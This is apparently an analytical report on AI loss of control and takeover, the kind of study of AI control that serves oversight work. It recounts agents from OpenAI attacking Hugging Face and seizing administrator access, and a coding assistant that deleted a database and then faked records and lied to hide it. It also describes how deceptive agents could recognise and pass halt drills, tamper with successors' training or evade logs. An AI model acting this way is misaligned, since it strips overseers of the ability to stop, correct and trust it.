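Even so, this was not a lasting foothold by the ladder's criterion. The people in charge of the 5 July response dealt with a compromised service because they did not know they faced a group of agents. Once they knew, they removed the agents' access within days. This fits METR's finding that agents could not withstand a high-priority shutdown. It is only partly reassuring, since the agents could not have survived a determined search but stayed active for weeks because nobody ordered one.

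The way the attack ended also doesn't prove much about OpenAI's control. Most of the agents on the board stopped early on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face's announcement. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, so the end of the attack is poor evidence that anyone was able to stop it.

The agents did not control a function either. They had administrator access to a research cluster, but staff could still shut down and rebuild the cluster. OpenAI kept the same leaders and governing institutions, and their orders took effect. The incident was therefore disobedience on a very large scale, in which the agents gained temporary footholds in two companies.

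### How close it came to a takeover

Cotra gave a more alarming assessment in a personal commentary, writing that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". On 30 August, after questions from readers, she explained that the route she had in mind went through "first taking over the AI company itself". She expected agents to be capable within six months of a hidden and lasting rogue deployment inside a developer, which is much less than a takeover. She later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that such a deployment was "quite likely to be possible within six months" unless security improved dramatically.

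Her figure expresses how much the agents' behaviour had changed in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. It is not a probability or a position on the ladder. The worst cheating in METR's earlier assessment involved single agents and lasted a few hours, but in July, hundreds of agents worked on joint projects for about five days. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many collected access and tools just because they might be useful to the group. Only about half a dozen of the roughly 1,200 agents considered telling a person what was happening, and none did.

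These are good reasons to worry about what agents may attempt, but to take over they would also have to overcome human resistance. Cotra concedes that the agents showed little interest in people and hardly tried to hide from them. Those that became administrators on 19 July were so conspicuous that OpenAI soon shut them down. She thinks this could easily change, because the same models understand people well enough in conversation. That is plausible but untested, and it will be hard to test on the model most involved, which OpenAI has locked away.

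Other experts thought even "rogue" was the wrong word. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it." Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own report, said it "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. All three appear to have spoken before the detailed reports of August, so they were not replying to Cotra.

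Those reports make it hard to argue that the agents simply did as they were told. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their task. The critics have a point about motive, though, because the agents were trying to pass a test and nobody has found evidence that they aimed to run OpenAI.

Why the agents attacked matters a great deal to what happens next, though it doesn't change the rung, because an agent with administrator access has that access whatever it wants. If impossible tasks drove the agents to attack, developers can remove much of the danger by finding and deleting such tasks. Cotra thinks the impossibility of the tasks played a larger part than their subject, since an agent with a biology task that it could not complete also broke out of its confinement. But even if developers delete impossible tasks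 from their tests, a customer may set one by accident, and an agent that cannot accept failure would then face the same pressure.

Some critics also object to saying that agents want things, because agents are only software. Cotra answers with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means describing a system as if it had goals when this helps predict what it will do. She adds that these goals may be as foreign to people as an ant's. Goals in this sense are enough for the definition of a takeover, which, like that of capture, does not depend on whether an AI system is conscious.

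### Direct and indirect takeover

Redwood Research distinguishes between direct and indirect takeover risk. Broadly, a takeover is *direct* if the AI systems now in use seize power themselves, and *indirect* if they help later systems seize it, for example by corrupting safety research or the training of their successors.

Suppose agents at the invented developer choose the next model's training examples and slip in some that teach it to put other agents' requests before the board's. They can do this without a rogue deployment or administrator access. For a year, the company appears to be on the bottom rung at worst. Then it puts the new model in charge of security and finds that the board cannot overrule the model.

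The two kinds of risk can also combine. In the scenario that worries Cotra most, between 100 and 10,000 hidden agents gain a foothold inside a developer, and the company's own progress makes them more powerful. They try to recruit each new model as it finishes training, or tamper with its training data, and they weaken the monitoring that might expose them.

Nobody has shown that agents tried anything like this in 2026. OpenAI did find that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training then reinforced it. This may have encouraged the behaviour seen in July. Behaviour can apparently carry over from training into later use without any agent planning it, and a deliberate attempt could work the same way.

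An indirect takeover would be slow, which would give people time to discover it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, thinks AI systems may not drive their own improvement at full speed until the 2030s. Cotra agrees that a slower pace would give people more chances, but points out that hidden agents could wait.

Discovery also depends on who investigates. The three investigators had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the models involved. They don't believe it held anything back, but Cotra says they would have found it very hard to tell if it had. A different developer's model would be a better choice, because copies of one model tend to behave alike, but it may not be capable enough to catch the most advanced systems.

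An indirect takeover should count as starting when the later systems become able to prevail over the board, and the earlier tampering should count as a cause. At the invented developer, an engineer could have prevented everything that followed by checking the training examples in the spring.

### When leaders hand over the company

AI systems can also come to run a developer because its leaders want them to. According to Cotra, companies are already handing AI research over to AI systems as fast as they can, and a rogue deployment would be hard to notice among so many authorised ones.

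Suppose the invented developer's agents have made better decisions than its executives for a year. The seven directors vote unanimously to let the agents set the budget, choose which models to train and approve releases. The directors keep their seats and agree to meet once a year. The agents now run the company, and nobody has broken a rule. Whether this is a takeover depends on whether the directors' consent gives the agents a right to control the company, or at least permission from those who have that right.

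Consent covers only what the directors are entitled to give away. If shareholders elect the board every year, this year's directors cannot promise that next year's will also stand aside. If the charter requires effective human supervision of agents, a vote to stand aside is invalid from the start. The board can also withdraw its consent. If it votes to take back the budget and the agents carry on regardless, they are in the same position as a chief executive who refuses to leave after her dismissal. The agents have taken over if the board then cannot readily remove them.

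Like a manager with her agents, a board that hands over work to AI agents is still delegating, however much it hands over, as long as it can undo this in time and without unacceptable losses. If everyone who knew how to run the company has left, or if every order to the machines passes through the agents, the board can no longer reverse the handover. The board has then lost control and the company has changed hands, even if the directors are delighted with the results.

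An irreversible handover to AI agents is a loss of control. It is also a takeover if the agents made it irreversible, for example by arranging for the last engineers who could replace them to lose their access. The takeover happens on the day the handover becomes irreversible, even if the board still consents to it. If the handover became irreversible because the company stopped training engineers, it becomes a takeover only if the agents refuse to give way once the board withdraws its consent.

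One could object that this lets the agents off too lightly, because directors who know that a refusal would have no effect may go on consenting for ever. Consent that the board renews after losing the power to refuse should indeed count for very little. The agreement that matters is the one the directors made while they could still refuse. If they knowingly agreed to a permanent handover and had the right to do so, the transfer was lawful, just as the sale of a company is lawful even if the owner later regrets it.

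It is also unclear how much the directors must know for their consent to count. If the agents wrote the briefings for the vote and left out known faults, the directors' consent is no more valid than a signature obtained by fraud. The case is harder to judge when the directors are ignorant but no one has deceived them. On 5 July 2026, for example, the people leading OpenAI's response did not know that agents had been cooperating, and no one had lied to them. A board that voted for a handover based on what those people knew would have been unaware of the cooperation, which was the most important fact.

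Requiring directors to have complete knowledge would rule out every handover, because no test can reproduce what AI systems will do once they run a company. A workable standard is that the directors know which decisions they are giving up, whether they can take them back, and what testers independent of the agents found. The standard should be stricter the harder the handover is to reverse, because the board would be less able to undo a mistake.

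| The directors' consent | Can they reverse the handover? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Informed and within their rights | Yes | Delegation |
| Informed and within their rights, including that the handover is permanent | No | A lawful change of hands, in which the board has given up control |
| Given for a reversible handover, which became permanent by neglect | No | Loss of control and a change of hands, but not yet a takeover |
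| Given for a reversible handover, which the agents made permanent | No | A takeover |
| Obtained by the agents' deceit | Yes | Not a takeover, because the board can still cancel the handover |
| Obtained by the agents' deceit | No | A takeover |
| Withdrawn, but the agents carry on | No | A takeover, at the latest from the day the consent ended |

These verdicts don't depend on whether the developer's customers agreed. The public benefits agency had no vote, and its contract may continue unchanged. But if the model starts to refuse too many claims after a permanent handover, no person at the developer can restore the old version.

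## Loss of control in organisations that deploy AI

The public benefits agency can lose control of the model it uses even when nothing is wrong at the developer. The developer's board may govern the company, and its engineers may be able to retrain or stop any model within an hour, but the agency may still have no way to undo a change in the drafts that its officials sign.

A deployer can direct the model through standing instructions, but it usually cannot retrain the model or stop the developer from changing or withdrawing it. A deployer that never had those abilities cannot lose them, but it can lose the ability to do its work without the model.

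Suppose 40 officials decided 1,000 claims a week by hand two years ago, or 25 each. The agency then bought the model and kept ten officials, who now each sign 100 of its drafts a week. An update raises the share of claims refused from 20 to 30 per cent, and the developer withdraws the old version. If the agency stops using the model, its ten officials can decide only 250 claims a week, and the queue grows by 750 a week.

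| | Two years ago | Now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Could direct, change and stop the model | Still can | In control |
| Agency | Could decide every claim without the model | Can decide a quarter of them | Has lost the ability to do without the model, and never had the ability to change it |
| Official | Decided each claim on its facts | Can reject a draft, but has a quarter of the time to check it | Controls any one claim, but no longer all of them |
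| Claimant | Could ask the official who had studied the claim to reconsider | Can ask an official who knows the claim mainly from the draft | Never controlled the model, but has lost a reliable way to get a mistake corrected |

The statement that "the model is under control" would be true of the developer but would not help the claimant. Conversely, if a thief copies the weights, the developer loses exclusive possession of the model, but nothing changes at the agency. If the contract required the developer to keep the old version running for a year, the agency would have time to hire and train officials, and the verdicts on the developer and the agency would differ less.

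### Where the officials' discretion went

The officials in this example have lost much of their discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the same change in large Dutch agencies long before modern AI. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, the officials who meet citizens decide individual cases and have considerable discretion. Dutch officials who awarded student grants sometimes had to estimate the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

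Computers reached the student grants office in the mid-1960s. At first they stored information and printed the officials' decisions, but each step the office automated needed standard criteria, which left officials less room for judgement. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officials still deal with citizens but enter their details in fixed electronic forms, and the software already contains many of the decisions. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, the officials who decided individual cases have largely gone, and the most important people are the system analysts and software designers.

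Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this as well as losses. They think computers have almost perfected the application of the law, and few people would want to bring back the rule about sewing. But they worry that nobody has worked out how to check the designers' discretion or treat difficult cases fairly. The usual safeguards were designed for decisions made by officials: a superior signs unusual decisions, a lawyer reviews them beforehand, and citizens can object or go to court. If an official wrongly treats a missing payslip as a sign of fraud, an appeal can correct her decision, but if a designer builds the same mistake into the software, a successful appeal may correct one claim and leave the software to repeat the mistake in thousands of others.

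The benefits agency is still a screen-level bureaucracy, because officials sign every decision. But an official with 100 drafts a week to sign resembles the uninformed superior in the Aghion–Tirole model, who has the right to decide but seldom knows enough to use that right.

The agency's position is also worse than that of the Dutch agencies in two ways. First, the people who shape the model work for another company, so the agency's managers cannot give them orders. Second, programmers wrote the Dutch decision rules, but a model acquires many of its tendencies in training, so perhaps nobody ever decided how it should treat a missing payslip. In that case, the official has lost discretion, and nobody who could explain how they used it has gained it.

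### Trust, reliance and authority

Officials who sign the model's drafts rely on it, but they may not trust it. Yasseri and colleagues warn against inferring one from the other. They define *trust* as what people expect of a system's competence and reliability, and *reliance* as whether and how they use its outputs. *Authority* consists of the decision rights attached to those outputs and the expectation that people will comply with them. *Legitimacy* is whether people consider the arrangement appropriate.

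Each of these can exist without the others. An employer may require staff to follow a system they distrust, and staff may value a system's advice without accepting that it should decide for them. Yasseri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends how to divide up work. At first a manager decides whether to adopt its recommendations. Later the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify departing from them. The system gains authority although its abilities have not changed.

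The benefits agency could make the same change with a short memo saying that drafts take effect unless an official writes a page explaining why they shouldn't. An official with 100 drafts a week would write very few such pages, whatever she thought of the model. A survey of officials' trust in the model would therefore miss the change.

The distinction also helps show how hard it would be for the agency to regain control. The agency can withdraw the model's authority in an afternoon by cancelling the memo, but it will rely on the model until it has hired and trained more officials, which could take a year. If managers confuse authority with reliance, they may cancel the memo and believe they have regained control.

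### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office's Horizon case shows how much harm a deployer can do when nobody can effectively challenge the authority of its records. Horizon is ordinary accounting software, not AI. It was not trained and has no goals. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu has supplied successive versions, the first through ICL Pathway. The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in about September 1999 and finished by early 2002.

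Postmasters run branches under contract with the Post Office. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), when Horizon's records showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the postmaster liable for the money. From 2000 to the autumn of 2013, it also prosecuted postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales for theft, fraud or false accounting, relying on the records to prove that money was missing. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases, some of them after 2013.

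Many of the losses had never happened, because errors in the software sometimes made a branch's accounts show false gains or losses. Some Fujitsu employees knew this before the Post Office installed the system. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version could make such errors. Even so, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The version that replaced it in 2010 had similar faults, and employees of both organisations knew about them.

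Postmasters complained almost from the start, but the Post Office rejected their complaints for years, even after Members of Parliament took up the cause. Its position was unusually strong because it was the other party to the postmasters' contracts, the user of the disputed records and, in England and Wales, the prosecutor. Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 claimants later sued together. In 2019, some twenty years after the first installations, a High Court judge accepted their main arguments in two judgments. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses* reports that the Post Office spent £100 million of public money defending the case.

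The exact number of wrongful convictions is uncertain. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry refers to "many hundreds" and estimates that about 7.5 per cent of the people prosecuted were acquitted. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, 50 to 60 of which did not end in conviction, and about 236 people sent to prison. These figures imply that the courts convicted about 925 to 950 people.

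Thousands more had to answer for losses that were not real, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports the inquiry's finding that at least 59 people contemplated suicide and more than 13 may have killed themselves. After a television drama caused a public outcry in 2024, Parliament passed a law to clear those convicted. According to Computer Weekly, taxpayers had paid over £1.5 billion in compensation by May 2026, and Fujitsu had paid nothing.

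The case shows how much administrative power can depend on records. A postmaster could count the cash in her till, but the Post Office and the courts acted on the figure in Horizon. A software error could lead investigators to pursue an innocent person without anyone taking over the Post Office. Its leaders and governing institutions stayed in place, and its staff carried out their orders.

Fujitsu could change the software. The Post Office could have stopped prosecuting people at any time, so it had not lost control in the sense of being unable to stop. But it could not reliably tell real losses from imaginary ones, so it could not achieve its own goal of accurate accounts. The postmasters had no control over Horizon and no dependable way to get a false figure corrected. On present evidence, the case also does not meet the test for capture, which would require an interested party to have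 deliberately steered the Post Office away from its purpose.

Trust explains only part of what happened. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The inquiry has left its conclusions on blame to a later volume. Many postmasters did not trust Horizon at all, but they were still bound by its figures because the Post Office's rules gave those figures authority.

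### Mapping instructions and feedback

Safety engineers have a method for finding weaknesses of this kind before they do harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an organisation and its machines as a set of control loops, in which someone gives instructions and information about the results comes back. The theory behind it, known as STAMP, holds that accidents happen when this control fails to keep a system within safe limits, which is possible even if every component works as its designers intended. STPA has four steps:

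1. Identify the *losses* to prevent and the *hazards*, or states of the system, that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who instructs whom and what feedback returns.
3. Look for unsafe instructions. An instruction can be missing when someone needs it, harmful when given, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these might occur.

The answer to the last step may be in any part of the loop, including the controller's picture of the system, which engineers call a *process model*.

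Barrett and colleagues listed ways in which AI could cause each part of a simple loop to fail, where the loop consists of people supervising a system that contains the AI. They tried out their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag chat messages about bomb plots. The operators might depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its errors. The agent might predict which of its decisions they will check, and follow their instructions only in those cases. In another scenario, the agent ignores an instruction to flag a certain word because doing so would swamp the staff with false alarms. The operators then force it to comply, which makes an attack more likely, so an analyst who treated the agent's disobedience as the hazard would be wrong.

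For the benefits agency, the loss is that a family goes without money it is entitled to. The hazard is that the model drafts wrong refusals and officials sign them. The agency's manager instructs the officials and writes the model's standing instructions, and the officials accept or reject the model's drafts. Feedback comes from the weekly refusal rate, a sample of claims that a senior official rechecks, and appeals.

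| Unsafe instruction | Example at the agency | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The refusal rate jumps, but the manager does not suspend the model. | Ten officials cannot do the work of 40. |
| Harmful | The manager tells the model to query missing payslips, and it begins to refuse self-employed people. | Nobody can predict how one new instruction will affect the model's other behaviour. |
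| Badly timed | The manager suspends the model two months after the update. | She waited for the results of appeals. |
| In force too briefly | The manager suspends the model for a week, then brings it back with the fault still there. | The sample of rechecked claims contained only easy ones. |

In the third example, with 1,000 claims a week, a rise in refusals from 20 to 30 per cent means 100 extra refusals a week. If the first appeals take eight weeks, up to 800 families may have wrongly lost money before the manager knows there is a problem. She sees the refusal rate within days, but she cannot tell from it alone whether the extra refusals are mistakes.

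The diagram would also need to include the developer, which can change the model without going through the manager. Barrett and colleagues left out rival controllers and the layers of management and regulation above the operators, although they acknowledge that both matter. This gap is serious for a deployer because each update can make the manager's understanding of the model out of date, and the developer may never hear about the families who lose their benefits. One remedy is to run last month's claims through every new version before it goes live and have officials examine the differences. Thirty days' notice of an update does little for an agency unless it runs such a test in that time.

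An arrow on a diagram can represent feedback that nobody pays attention to. The Post Office received complaints about Horizon from the beginning but went on asserting that Horizon's data was reliable. Controls can also weaken slowly as staff grow complacent after a long period without accidents, so Barrett and colleagues recommend auditing the controls regularly. They prefer STPA to many traditional methods, partly because it has found hazards in other fields that less structured methods missed. But they do not claim that their framework is the best possible, or that any method is sure to find every hazard. Whether the framework would apply to AI far more capable than its supervisors is an open question.

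### Gradual disempowerment

STPA looks at one organisation at a time. If thousands of agencies, companies and courts come to depend on AI as the benefits agency has, people in general could lose control of the institutions they live under. This would be an extreme form of passive loss of control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen without any AI system planning it, and even if each system did what its users asked. Their argument has six premises:

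1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
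5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and use the new law to grow wealthier.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. The best evidence for this comes from states. Governments that need taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers have reasons to give them schools and political rights, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. *Rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to behave similarly. This is plausible but not inevitable.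 Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

The last premise is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. That outcome would lead to people being unable to feed themselves only if voters and governments failed to act over a long period in which they still had some power.

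The most natural objection is that people would notice what was happening and take the work back, and a delegation that people can reverse is not a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who tried would be at a competitive disadvantage. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that does not, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. People would also lose the skills to do the work. Once they expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to teach them, so the skills may start to decline before AI can do the job well.

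They also do not expect institutions to keep one another in check. If governments support people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people become dependent on the state at a time when the state depends less on them.

The argument from competition applies less well to the benefits agency than to a company, because claimants cannot take their claims to a rival. A finance ministry can exert much the same pressure by comparing the cost of 40 officials with the cost of ten, but a legislature could decide to pay for all 40. The argument from lost skills applies in full, because money alone will not restore the old service if nobody remembers how to judge a difficult claim.

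Horizon gives some support to both sides. Postmasters noticed the problem almost at once, but this helped them little for nearly twenty years. Judges, journalists, campaigners and members of Parliament did eventually reverse the Post Office's position, and all of them could form a view without relying on Horizon. A claimant would have a much worse chance of a successful appeal if the tribunal used the same model as the agency. To remain able to return to human decisions, the agency would have to keep deciding some claims by hand and pay officials for work that the model could do more cheaply.

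## Measuring control and testing the definitions

Measuring control means deliberately using it and recording what happens. The benefits agency cannot tell whether its officials could still manage without the model unless it makes them try. Similarly, a board that believes it can stop its agents cannot tell whether it is right unless it tries to stop them.

### Five proposed tests

The tests in this table are proposals, not an established standard, and the time limits are only examples. A regulator or a large customer could ask the invented developer to run them and send its own people to watch.

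| Test | What happens at the invented developer | Pass mark, set beforehand | Layer it probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome order | The board moves a quarter of the computing time from training the next model to outside safety testing for a month. | The data centre's bills show the change within three days. | Administrative power |
| Replacement | The board puts an acting chief executive in charge for a week, without warning. | Within a day, staff and agents follow her orders and refuse her predecessor's. | Leaders and governing institutions, and whether administrative power follows them |
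| Halt | Staff stop every copy of one model. | After an hour, a count in which agents had no part finds no copy running. | Administrative power, as control over the AI system |
| Matching records | An auditor picks 300 actions from outside records and looks for them in the agents' logs. | Every action appears in the logs as it happened. | Administrative power, especially the records the board relies on |
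| Restoration | Staff bring back last month's benefits model and the access permissions that went with it. | The agency has the old model again within four hours. | Administrative power, and governing institutions if staff also have to reverse a change of rules |

The order has to be unwelcome, because people and agents will carry out an order that suits them no matter who is in charge. It also has to be legitimate, because if the charter barred the board from interfering with training, a refusal would show that the rules work. The order in the table loses about 2 per cent of a year's computing time, annoys executives and investors, and conflicts with the training of any agents rewarded for finishing jobs quickly. If the order isn't carried out, the auditor can look for the obstacle by noting when each person or program passed it on.

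Replacing the chief executive for a week is a fairly easy test. OpenAI's board might well have passed it in October 2023, because employees would have no reason to resign over a temporary absence. A month later, the same board dismissed the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. The drill can reveal passwords that nobody transferred, but not what people would do in a dispute over control. The auditor should therefore also list the employees and suppliers the company could not do without, and what each would gain by siding with the chief executive.

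For the halt test, suppose all 30,000 agents run on one model and 29,940 of them, or 99.8 per cent, stop within the hour. If each of the remaining 60, and each new copy, can start one more copy every hour, there will be 30,720 after nine hours. The test must therefore count as passed only if every copy stops, and the count should come from electricity meters and network traffic, not from scheduling software that the agents maintain. Stopping one part of the data centre at a time would cost less, but agents could move their work to another part, so staff should occasionally stop everything at once.

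The auditor starts from outside records because nobody can find a missing entry by reading the log alone. If 1 per cent of actions were missing from the logs, a random sample of 300 actions would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). So a sample with no missing actions is good evidence that the logs are nearly complete, but poor evidence against a few serious omissions. If agents take a million actions a week and hide 50, a sample of 300 has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of including any of the 50. The auditor should therefore check every action of the most dangerous kinds, such as creating an administrator account.

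Restoration time needs more than one measurement. The developer might bring back the old model in three hours, while the agency needs a year to hire and train enough officials to work without it. Averaging the two would hide the agency's figure, which is the one that matters if the developer goes bankrupt. The time between the fault and its discovery also needs its own measurement, because even a quick repair can come two months after a family has lost its income.

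Suppose the invented developer passes the tests for the unwelcome order, the matching records and the restoration. Its halt test leaves 60 copies running because an engineer set them up for an experiment and forgot to list them. In the replacement test, the system that approves agents' work keeps accepting the old chief executive's password for five days. The board can direct its agents and undo an update, but it cannot stop every copy or fully transfer administrative power. Nobody has taken over the company. The results show a *loss* of control only if the developer passed the same tests earlier, so it should first run them when it puts a system into use.

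A developer could pass all five tests and still have serious problems. If someone had stolen the weights, the stolen copy would keep running elsewhere during the halt test. A developer with a captured board would pass easily, because staff and agents would still carry out the board's orders. The fault lies in what the board orders, so an assessor has to compare its decisions with its stated purpose to find capture.

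### Systems that behave well during drills

A drill may not expose a deceptive system, which could recognise the test, obey, and resist only a real attempt to stop it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that AI systems have already adjusted their behaviour under evaluation. The evidence is less settled on how well models understand their own situation, including whether they can tell a test from real use. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible" that near-future models would have this understanding, mostly because one well-designed study found that the models it tested lacked it. But a more generous reading of the same studies would reverse that rating, and the models tested are now old.

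The objection holds for drills that the system can recognise. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agents are deceptive, meaning that they would resist a real halt. Honest agents pass the drill 95 per cent of the time, failing only because of ordinary faults, and deceptive agents pass 90 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the agents are deceptive is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.855), or about 9.5 per cent, so the board has learned almost nothing about their honesty. If staff could hide the drill among real orders so well that deceptive agents passed only 20 per cent of the time, a pass would reduce the chance to about 2.3 per cent.

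Hiding drills from models will become harder as the models improve, so it is safer to test methods that work whether or not the system cooperates. If staff can cut the power to every machine on which they run the model, they can stop deceptive agents as well as honest ones, provided no copy is running elsewhere. People can also play agents that resist, much as a METR researcher did inside Anthropic. This shows whether the safeguards would stop a person of that skill, so the exercise has to become harder as agents become more skilful.

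No drill can rule out that a system is waiting for a single opportunity, so the claim "the developer can stop its AI" goes beyond what anyone has tested. A certificate should instead state the conditions of the test, for example that on 3 March staff stopped every copy on the company's own machines while a team of six tried to prevent it.

### Indicators and warning levels

Drills take place on chosen days, and someone has to watch for trouble in between. Intelligence analysts faced a similar problem in the Cold War, when they wanted to know of an attack before the missiles flew. They distinguished an *indicator*, which is something to watch for, from an *indication*, which is evidence that it is happening. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method to AI, drawing on closed discussions with developers and researchers in 2025, and propose seven indicators:

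- *Scheming*: secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to be aligned.
- *Manipulation*: finding vulnerable people or weak oversight and exploiting them.
- *Deception*: systematically giving people false beliefs, by lying or leaving things out.
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, computing power or human help beyond what people have allowed.
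- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing a goal that gave the right results in training but gives wrong ones elsewhere.
- *Drift*: gradually losing alignment in use.

They pair these with warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation. At Level 1, the indications come only from research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers several real incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

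A case discussed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows how hard it can be to assign a level. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database while under explicit instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in such behaviour. The incident was isolated and people contained it quickly, which suggests Level 2. But it also involved these three indicators, along with concealment and harm, all of which appear under Level 4. The executive summary of their report does not state whether a case must meet every criterion for a level or only one, so two careful readers could disagree by two levels.

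Control depends on what people can do, but the indicators describe AI behaviour. Only Level 5 refers directly to lost control, so the indicators are most useful for deciding when to run the next halt test.

### Detection from open sources

A developer that fails a test may prefer not to tell anyone. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, ask how much outsiders could find out from *open-source intelligence*, which means collecting and analysing information that is publicly available. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety, and identified 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. These are some of their ratings:

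| Trace | How feasible to observe | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High |
| Far more thorough or sophisticated work than the task needs | High | High |
| Requests to the companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
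| Budgets, purchases and official filings that show an institution changing | High | Medium |
| Activity that never pauses or is too fast for a person | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

The third trace exists because an advanced agent needs a large model to reason with, and a small number of cloud companies run most of these models. An agent that escaped from its developer would still have to send its requests to one of these companies. Bollinger and colleagues call this dependence the most reliable structural point for detection at present. But it is little help in detecting an agent that runs published weights on its own hardware, and they warn that outside observers will see less as more agents run locally.

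They also claim that outsiders can pursue their three priorities without help from AI developers. The priorities are users' conversations, unexpected connections or copies, and explanations that conceal what a system is doing. The claim seems too optimistic for connections and copies, which they rate in their table as hard to observe without a regulator's powers. It is more convincing for conversations, because the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already documented hundreds of incidents from conversations that users shared publicly.

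Budgets and filings may matter most for deployers. When the benefits agency went from 40 officials to ten, the cut would have appeared in its published accounts, and anyone could have asked how the agency would manage without the model. Bollinger and colleagues consider this kind of slow institutional change the more immediate danger, because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. They recommend watching how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does, since operators check its work less carefully once it has proved useful.

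The paper does not claim that open sources can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and it had no confirmed case on which to test its methods. It came out less than three weeks before agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the attack first but could not identify the attacker, which fits the paper's view that outsiders can detect signs of an incident but usually need private records to explain them.

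### A model of cooperative and uncooperative work

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a mathematical model of whether people will keep control as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. The model addresses where things are heading, which separate incidents do not show. It classes each task in this work as uncooperative or cooperative. *Uncooperative* work makes future systems harder to oversee and correct, and more likely to produce successors with the same tendency. *Cooperative* work does the opposite. If a system misbehaves on 5 per cent of its tasks, 5 per cent of its work counts as uncooperative.

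Four processes change the balance. *Leakage* occurs when people and cooperative AI systems accidentally produce some uncooperative work. *Self-propagation* occurs when uncooperative work leads to more of it, for instance when a system tampers with its successor's training data. *Detection* finds misbehaviour so that developers can fix it. *Evasion* keeps misbehaviour hidden, partly through deliberate effort and partly because larger systems are harder to watch.

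Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *c* = 1 − *u* the cooperative share, and *h* the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. *U* is new uncooperative work and *T* is all new work. With simpler symbols than EleutherAI's, and with two values that are close to 1 rounded to 1, the main equations are:

- *u*′ = γ × (*U* ÷ *T* − *u*)
- *U* = (1 − *x*) × [*k* × (*c* + *h*) + *r* × *u*]
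- *O* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *e*)
- *m*′ = (*c* + *h*) ÷ *T* − *m*
- *e*′ = 1 + *a* × *u* ÷ *T* − *e*

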